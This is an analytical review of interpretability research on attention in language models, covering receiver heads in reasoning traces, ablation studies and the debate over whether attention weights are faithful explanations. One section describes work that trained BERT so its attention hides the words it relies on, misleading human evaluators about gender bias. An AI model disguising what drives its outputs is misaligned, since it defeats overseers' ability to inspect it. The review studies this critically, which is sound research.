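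| Sentence | What the model writes | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | It should check the 20-bit answer | Suppression: affects 43 and 66 |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal | Resampling: highest importance in the trace |
| 20 | "Let me compute each term:" | Receiver heads |
| 34 | The formula for counting bits | Receiver heads |
| 42 | Its earlier answer was 20 bits | Receiver heads |
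| 46 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | Receiver heads; suppression: affected by 32 |
| 59 | "That seems correct." | Receiver heads; suppression: affected by 32 |
| 64 | The argument for 20 bits again | Receiver heads |

The six sentences marked for receiver heads are the examples Bogdan and colleagues give in a summary of their work. These sentences divide the trace into sensible stages, such as computing the decimal value and noticing the conflict. But they don't include sentence 13, which had the largest effect on the answer.

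A plausible reason is that once the model has written out the decimal conversion, later sentences can use the result without attending much to the proposal in sentence 13. That sentence could then be decisive through the text it led the model to write, even though it receives only modest attention itself. The reverse may be true of "That seems correct.", which could receive attention because it marks the end of a stage, even if it has little influence on the answer.

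### Did training on reasoning create the pattern?

These results all describe a model after its training, so they don't show what the training changed. To find out, Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B. They selected the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model, averaged the attention each sentence received through them, and sorted the sentences by this average.

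Compared with the base model, the reasoning model gave 1.8 times as much attention to the top percentile of sentences and less attention to sentences with low scores. Attention thus moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. This rules out the explanation that fine-tuning merely moved attention away from a sink, because that should have raised the scores of sentences in general.

The same comparison for R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no difference from its base model. Bogdan and colleagues therefore call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous" in the appendix, but in the introduction they state without qualification that attention is more diffuse in base models. One positive result from two pairs of models is weak support for a general claim. The sample is also small, because the 20 traces contain about 2,900 sentences and the top percentile is at most 29 of them, possibly from only a few traces.

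Even for Qwen, the ratio says less about learning than it may seem to:

- The reasoning model's own traces are the test texts. They resemble its training data and are less familiar to the base model, which may attend more diffusely to any unfamiliar style. Running both models on solutions by people, or by the base model, would test this.
- Each model has its own 16 heads and its own ranking of sentences. A sharper peak in the reasoning model doesn't tell us whether training sharpened existing heads or made receiver heads of others. Following the same heads through both models would.
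- The base model's heads may already favour planning sentences. If they do, training made an existing preference stronger. If they favour other sentences, it changed what the heads select, which would be much better evidence of task-specific structure.
- Fine-tuning on any long documents might have the same effect. A control model could train on traces with their sentences in random order, or on equally long texts without reasoning.

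The heads may already have existed in the base model. Retrieval heads mostly survive fine-tuning, as the previous section described, and the Llama result suggests that a base model can have receiver heads as pronounced as those of the reasoning model made from it.

### Disabling receiver heads

If receiver heads play a special part in reasoning, disabling them should hurt performance more than disabling other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved 10% to 90% of the time, with 16 attempts at each. For each receiver head they disabled, they disabled another head from the same layer in the control condition. Matching the layers matters because receiver heads cluster in late layers, which may be more or less important than early ones regardless of what their heads do.

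| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The two conditions differed significantly only with 512 heads disabled (p = .02), and the difference remained when Bogdan and colleagues excluded attempts that had not reached an answer within 16,384 tokens.

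But 512 is over a quarter of all the heads, far more than the 16 used to describe the attention pattern. Disabling the control heads lowered the score by 27 points, nearly three quarters of the 36-point drop from disabling the receiver heads. So most of the drop comes from disabling that many heads, regardless of which ones. In some late layers, more than half the heads counted as receiver heads, so the researchers had to fill the control group with the lowest-kurtosis heads, and some heads ended up in both groups.

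The p-value accounts for variation between problems but not for the choice of control heads. A single random set is a weak baseline, as Kadir and Sonntag showed. The experiment also treats each head as a whole, so it can't separate a head's focus on particular sentences from anything else the head does.

*Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, a small follow-up, tested how disabling receiver heads affects sentence importance. It used one MATH problem and 12 continuations, with the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models. With receiver heads disabled, the counterfactual importance of planning sentences doubled and that of active computation sentences fell. With random heads disabled, importance fell to about zero for every sentence type except planning, whose importance rose again.

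So planning gained importance under both treatments, and the rise can't be specific to receiver heads. The samples are also too small to support strong conclusions. With 12 continuations and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 14 percentage points, and it grows when the analysis splits the continuations by whether the replacement was similar or different. In a separate test, disabling receiver heads in Qwen3 14B, a newer model, had no significant effect.

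### Replications on other tasks and models

In *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same methods to law. They generated 92 fictional criminal cases, asked models for verdicts, and focused on 18 cases in which the verdict varied between attempts. For example, one defendant has 47 grams of cocaine and says he bought in bulk for his own use.

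Resampling again found sentences that could change the outcome. In a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters, these sentences generally recalled facts of the case, whereas in mathematics the sentences that mattered most had expressed planning or uncertainty. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that a verdict depends on weighing many facts, while a mathematical solution depends more on choosing an approach. If so, the importance of planning reflects the task, and it would be too broad to claim that reasoning models have learned to organise their work around plans.

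They also measured average attention to each sentence in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Recent sentences received the most attention whether or not they mattered, and most of the important sentences received less than average. The correlation between attention and importance was only r = .23. The .22 from mathematics was based on selected heads and effects on later sentences, while this figure was based on average attention and effects on the verdict, so the similar values should not be read as a replication.

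JeaniceK and colleagues found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31, and described this as consistent with the original findings. But Bogdan and colleagues saw no increase towards the later layers in that model, only in Qwen. The legal result includes a plot for one case, so the type of text may explain the difference. The location of receiver heads could depend as much on the input text as on the model's training.

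Their causal test may also have picked up simple copying. They removed each sentence from the trace and measured the effect on the model's predictions for later ones. Removing sentence 3 strongly affected sentence 19, but both contain "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold. The effect may come from induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. The base-16 trace may have the same problem, because the model repeats its decimal conversion almost word for word. If removing the first copy strongly affected predictions for the second, that would not be evidence of anything more than copying.

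JeaniceK and colleagues saw little overlap between the sentences their different measures picked out, and contrast this with high correlations in the original study. Those correlations were around .2, so little visible overlap is roughly what we should expect. JeaniceK and colleagues also used different models for different measures, which would reduce the overlap further.

*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with an ordinary instruction-tuned one, Gemma-3-4B-IT, on 100 solutions to school arithmetic problems. It counted the heads above each model's own 99th percentile of kurtosis as receiver heads:

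| Model | Receiver heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 12 | 1,152 | 1.04% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 3 | 272 | 1.10% |

As the post acknowledges, the cutoff guarantees a share of about 1% in any model, so the similar shares are not a finding. The heads' locations are more informative. Kurtosis rises sharply in the second half of Qwen's layers, while Gemma's few receiver heads are mostly in early layers.

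But the two models come from different companies and differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in training on reasoning. The post also didn't match the length of their solutions, which directly affects kurtosis. It suggests that Gemma's base model would have been a cleaner comparison, but the models would still come from different companies. A non-reasoning Qwen model of the same size, reading the same solutions, would be a better comparison.

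### Later uses and alternatives

Other researchers have begun to use receiver heads as a tool. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) selects heads by kurtosis in a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and gives each sentence a *broadcasting score*, the attention it receives through these heads from sentences several steps later. It treats high-scoring sentences as thought anchors, or sentences that steer the rest of the trace. Google's Gemini 3 labels them using the original study's function categories and classifies many as planning or self-reflective.

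This agrees with the earlier results on mathematics, but both steps have the same weaknesses as those results. A high broadcasting score means that certain heads repeatedly attend to a sentence. The score has a correlation of .22 with resampling, so many high-scoring sentences may have little influence on what follows, and many influential ones will have low scores.

The main advantage of measuring attention is that it takes much less compute than resampling. Resampling a 144-sentence trace 100 times at each sentence requires generating about 30 million tokens, assuming that half the trace remains to be written on average. Receiver-head scores need only a single pass over the trace's 4,208 tokens. They could be useful for choosing which sentences to resample, as long as researchers don't treat the shortlist itself as the result.

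Recent methods for measuring influence rely less on attention. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) mainly use resampling. They treat the trace up to a given sentence as defining a distribution over what the model might write next, so a single trace is only one sample. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* divides a trace into units and estimates how much each one contributes to the log probability of later output. The number of passes through the model grows only linearly with the number of units, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, its scores reflected the models' behaviour better than the alternatives did, and the structure of the traces differed notably between models and subjects. Scoring the same traces with receiver heads, in both a base model and the reasoning model trained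 from it, would show whether training shifts attention towards the units that contribute most to later output.

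## Do attention weights show what a model uses?

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the model's output, and *plausible* if it makes sense to a person. A matrix in which william's "no" attends to Cat's question gives a plausible explanation of how the model orders the dialogue. It is faithful only if the model's output depends on that link. In 2019, four groups of researchers tested whether attention weights are faithful and disagreed.

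### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors, with one weight per word, and a final layer makes the prediction from this average. The researchers compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction responds to a slight change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes without the word.

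They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

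Attention matched the gradients much better when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler layer that processes each word separately. For film reviews, τ rose to about 0.65. A BiLSTM's vector for one word can contain information from any other word, so a large weight on "waste" doesn't necessarily mean that "waste" itself matters.

They also changed the weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. In one review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model attends strongly to "waste" and puts the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They found other weights that concentrate on "was" and leave the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. In every task, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts. One exception was hospital records in which the model had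 found diabetes. There, different weights usually changed the result, probably because a few words in the record revealed the diagnosis.

### Removing the most-attended sentence

The experiments in Serrano and Smith (2019), *Is Attention Interpretable?*, come closest to the sentence-level case. Some of their classifiers have two attention layers. The first combines the words of each sentence into one vector, and the second combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. The second layer therefore has one weight per sentence, with no need to pool word-level weights.

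Serrano and Smith set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a random sentence. These are the results for a recurrent model that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics:

| | Removing a random sentence changes the decision | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top sentence changes the decision | 0.5% | 8.7% |
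| It doesn't | 1.3% | 89.6% |

Removing the top sentence changed 9.2% of the decisions, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. So attention identifies influential sentences far better than chance, but for about nine texts in ten, neither removal changed the decision. The model may still have used the top sentence in those texts, because removing a single sentence can't distinguish an unused sentence from a redundant one. For example, if three sentences in a post mention football, the model can lose any one of them and still choose "sports".

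Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights usually worked better than ranking them by the weights. In every model that mixes information between neighbouring items before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler network.

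### Objections to the first experiments

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for those weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words and the model outputs a single probability, which means many sets of weights must give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

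Wiegreffe and Pinter first made all the attention weights equal to check whether the tasks need attention. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news-classification tasks, which they excluded because changing the weights can't have much effect in such tasks. On diabetes detection, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Then they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. On all four remaining tasks, some of these adversarial models matched the original's F1, even though their attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Attention is therefore still easy to manipulate, but less so than the separate search on each text had suggested.

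The most informative test used attention weights to guide a simpler classifier. This classifier processes each word separately and averages the results with weights that the researchers give it. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
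| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is good evidence that training shapes attention in a useful way. It is weaker evidence that the original model relies on its weights, because a different classifier used them here. The adversarial model for long reviews classified them as well as the original did, even though its weights didn't help the simple classifier much. Evidently, a model can do the task even when its attention weights are a poor indication of which words matter.

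### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they use. They chose "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on the impermissible words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 if these words get no attention and grows without limit as a approaches 1.

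One of the tasks has exactly two sentences per text. The first comes from a film review and the second is the opening of a random Wikipedia article. The model has to judge the sentiment, so only the first sentence is useful, and Pruthi and colleagues made all of it impermissible. The results for BERT were:

| | Accuracy | Attention on the review, in the head with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Review deleted | 50.4% | – |
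| No penalty | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| λ = 0.1 | 90.7% | below 0.01% |
| λ = 1 | 90.2% | below 0.01% |

These percentages describe attention from the start token. The penalised model must use the review, since nothing else in the text could give it 90% accuracy, but someone judging by sentence-level attention would conclude that the model ignores it.

Pruthi and colleagues explain how simpler models use words that get little attention, but not how BERT does. In a task where pronouns reveal the answer, they set the pronouns' attention weights to zero in a trained BiLSTM. It still classified over 99% of texts correctly because the neighbouring words' vectors already contained the information. The same change reduced accuracy to about 50% in a model that attends directly to separate word vectors, since each vector represents only its own word. That model had learned pronoun vectors of larger magnitude,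 which made up for their small weights.

Manipulated attention misled three graduate students who looked at highlighted biographies from models that used gender to help distinguish surgeons from other physicians. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the models had ordinary attention, but none when the attention was manipulated.

These experiments show that low attention to a sentence doesn't prove the model isn't using it. They don't imply that most attention maps are misleading, because ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty of this kind.

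### What carries over to Transformers

Only Pruthi and colleagues tested a Transformer. The main results in the other three papers come from recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output (two in Serrano and Smith's sentence models), so their attention weights affect the prediction fairly directly. In BERT, the weights in the first 11 layers can only affect the prediction through later layers, so each matrix probably explains less. But a Transformer's attention matrices together describe every route between sentences, whereas recurrent networks can also pass information between words without attention.

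The problem of alternative weights carries over. In a head, a querying token that attends to a text of 200 tokens has 200 weights. If the head's value vectors have 64 entries each, keeping its output the same requires 64 equations, and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 requires one more. That leaves at least 135 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the output.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect. They isolate the effective components of an attention matrix, which they call "efficient attention", and report that these provide minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that require context. However, this result applies to a filtered matrix, and studies of sentence-level attention have pooled the raw one. *Attention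 Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the dispute have relied mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support.

### Large weights on small vectors

What token j contributes to a head's output for token i depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, cite work from the same year in which Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the weights alone can be insufficient for understanding a head. The size of the contribution is

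‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is token j's vector when it enters the layer, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after the head's output matrix. The double bars denote the length of a vector. Suppose a querying token attends to a full stop and a number:

| Attended token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Number | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

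The full stop gets nine times as much attention as the number, but the number contributes more than five times as much. Attention sinks are probably a common case of tokens that get a lot of attention but contribute little. A tiny weight can also have a large effect, as with the longer pronoun vectors that Pruthi and colleagues observed.

To measure a whole sentence's contribution, it is better to add its tokens' contribution vectors and take the length of the sum than to add the vectors' lengths. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 0.5 in opposite directions, the sentence contributes nothing, although the lengths add up to 1. Even a large contribution may not affect the answer, because later layers may not use the direction it points in. Norms therefore improve on weights, but they measure contributions within one layer, not their effect on the output.

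### Tracing attention back to the input

Information moves between tokens from layer to layer, so attention to the position of "none here" in layer 8 may be attention to information the model copied there from Cat's question.

*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows this mixing through the layers. Each layer adds its attention output to the vector that the token already had, so part of the old vector always remains. Rollout assumes that half of it does. It averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results:

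R = Ã₂Ã₁, where Ã = ½A + ½I

Suppose that the question and its two replies are one token each, with these attention weights:

| Querying token | To the question | To "none" | To "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "none", layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "no", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "no", layer 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, "no" doesn't attend to the question at all. After averaging with the identity matrix, it takes 0.45 from "none" and 0.55 from itself. In layer 1, "none" took 0.4 from the question and "no" took 0.05. The question's share in the final vector of "no" is therefore

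0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.21

The shares of "none" and "no" are about 0.30 and 0.50, so a fifth of the information comes from a sentence with a weight of zero in the last layer. But the estimate depends heavily on how much of the old vectors the layers are assumed to keep. If they kept nothing, the question's share would be 0.73.

*Layer-wise Attention Tracing* works backwards from the output. It gives the token that produces the answer a weight of 1, divides that weight among the tokens it attends to, and repeats the division in each lower layer. If it used the same averaged matrices as rollout, the result would be that token's row of the rollout matrix. Starting from the answer is useful in a classifier such as BERT, where most rows in the last layer have no effect on the prediction.

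A third method, *attention flow*, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the path through "none" carries 0.4 and the path through "no" carries 0.05, for a total of 0.45. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path, so it rates long chains of strong links lower than flow does.

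To follow attention between sentences, one should trace it between tokens first and then pool the results by sentence. Suppose a comma in Thomas's reply collects the question's content, but William's "no" attends only to the word "none" in that reply. Pooling first and then multiplying the sentence matrices would link the question to "no", although no path between tokens connects them.

None of these methods accounts for value vectors or the feed-forward layers between attention layers. They estimate how information could have spread through the model, but do not test whether the output depends on it.

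### Learning without a change in attention

A model can also learn a task through parameters that don't compute attention. In addition to the random GPT-2 described earlier, Lu and colleagues tested a pretrained GPT-2 with its attention and feed-forward layers frozen. For one image task, they trained only about 0.09% of the parameters. The model matched fully trained Transformers on several tasks, even though none of the tasks involved ordinary text.

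However, attention weights can change during training even when the matrices that compute queries and keys are frozen. In a task that compares two strings of bits, the first layer came to attend to the two bits that determine each output. In a task that restores a partly hidden string, the model came to attend to the matching string among five candidates. So a change in attention weights doesn't show which parameters changed.

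The attention map stays the same only if training is restricted to the output layer. Lu and colleagues tried this with a pretrained model on ListOps, a task that involves computing nested operations such as taking the largest of several numbers. Accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 38.4% when they also trained the other parts. With random attention layers and a trained output layer, it was only 17%. The pretrained layers therefore already provided something useful, and the output layer learned to use it without any change in the attention maps. The size of this effect is uncertain, since a separate experiment in the same paper reports only 15% when just the output layer is trained.

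The absence of a pattern is also hard to interpret. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, pretrained RoBERTa models with an extra objective that pushed many heads towards simple patterns, such as attending to the next or previous token. The models learned faster and did well on language tasks, although no single head linked pronouns to what they refer to. Earlier studies had found such heads in BERT. The ability may be spread over several heads or depend on other parts of the model, so looking only at the best head could miss it.

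### Attention and human reading

If fine-tuning teaches a model which words matter for a task, its attention might become more like that of people doing the same task. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eye-tracking data from 12 native English speakers, who read film reviews to judge their sentiment and Wikipedia sentences to find relations between entities. The study correlated the time people spent looking at each word with the attention the word received from BERT and other models.

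Fine-tuning BERT on the same tasks did not significantly change the correlations. But the result depends on how one measures attention. The participants had read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences both with the task and without it, and the correlations for these were:

| Measure of BERT's attention | Natural reading | Reading for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, pretrained | .69 | .62 |
| Flow, fine-tuned | .67 | .61 |
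| Last-layer average, pretrained | .12 | .12 |
| Last-layer average, fine-tuned | .15 | .23 |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on attention flow. Attention averaged over the heads in the last layer moved closer to human reading, more so for task reading than for natural reading, as one would expect from task-specific learning. But its correlation with task reading was still weak, at .23, and 48 sentences are too few to conclude much from the increase. Word rarity alone predicted task reading better, with a correlation of .49, since people look longer at rare words.

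Matching human reading would make attention more plausible but not more faithful. To test faithfulness, Brandl and colleagues gave the fine-tuned BERT only the highest-ranked words of a sentence, gradually added the rest, and measured how quickly the correct answer became probable. Rankings from small networks trained only on the task worked best, ahead of attention flow from large pretrained models. The small networks also concentrated their scores on fewer words, with an entropy of 1.8 to 3.0 bits, compared with about 3.6 for attention flow and 4.09 for an even spread. Brandl and colleagues conclude that attention with lower entropy is more faithful.

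Low entropy can't be the cause, though, because the test uses only how the words rank. Squaring the weights and rescaling them lowers the entropy but keeps the ranking. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The small networks' scores also came from a different method, which passes the output score backwards through the network. That method, or training only on the task, could explain their advantage. A sharp pattern in a sentence matrix is therefore not, by itself, a sign of faithfulness.

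### Gradients and interventions

Cui and colleagues scored attention weights with *integrated gradients*, a method that accounts for both the size of a weight and its effect on the output. It scales the weights up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient of the output with respect to each weight along the way, and multiplies this average by the weight. A weight of 0.1 with an average gradient of 3 therefore gets a score of 0.3, which is higher than the score of 0 for a weight of 0.8 with an average gradient of 0.

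Cui and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions that require common sense, such as one about where a bird might live. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they checked whether the answer attends more to the key concept in the question ("bird") than to any other word there. Averaged over all heads, this was true for 12.4% of questions before fine-tuning and 17.4% after, compared with 10.5% for random weights. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rose only from 13.2% to 13.5%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened these links mainly in text like the fine-tuning data. They concluded from both the attention weights and the gradient scores that BERT uses such links to answer.

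Interventions such as masking a sentence or disabling a head test more directly what a model depends on, but they may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a sentence gets 0.6 of a token's attention. If this is set to zero, the token's remaining weights add up to 0.4 instead of 1, so its attention output may become unusually small. Serrano and Smith avoided this by rescaling the remaining weights, but here that multiplies each of them by 2.5, so a change in the output may come from the added emphasis on the other sentences. Masking the scores before the softmax has the same effect. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since the weights add up to only 0.5 halfway along its path.

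Better controls can reduce the problem. One can also mask an irrelevant sentence that receives similar attention and subtract the effect, or replace a head's output with its average over many texts, which is closer than zero to what later layers normally receive. To test the effect of fine-tuning, one could replace one head's attention weights in the fine-tuned model with those the pretrained model computes for the same text. If the model then orders dialogues less well, the change in that head's attention probably matters. This combination is still artificial, so the test would also need the same replacement in a control head whose attention changed by as much.

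Changing the text itself keeps the input natural. If Cat asked for wheat instead of clay, the replies would still make sense, and we could check whether the model's representation of "no" changes. This measures how much the representation depends on the content of the question, but it doesn't show which heads carried the information.

Recent studies of whole sentences and passages differ on how well attention predicts the results of interventions. The receiver heads in *Thought Anchors* predicted them only weakly, while the learned combination of heads in the study by Cohen-Wang and colleagues did much better. The studies used different models and tasks, but they also chose heads differently. *Thought Anchors* chose them by the shape of their attention, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the measured effects of hiding text. Attention seems to contain much of the information about what a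 model uses, but finding the heads that carry it may first require interventions.
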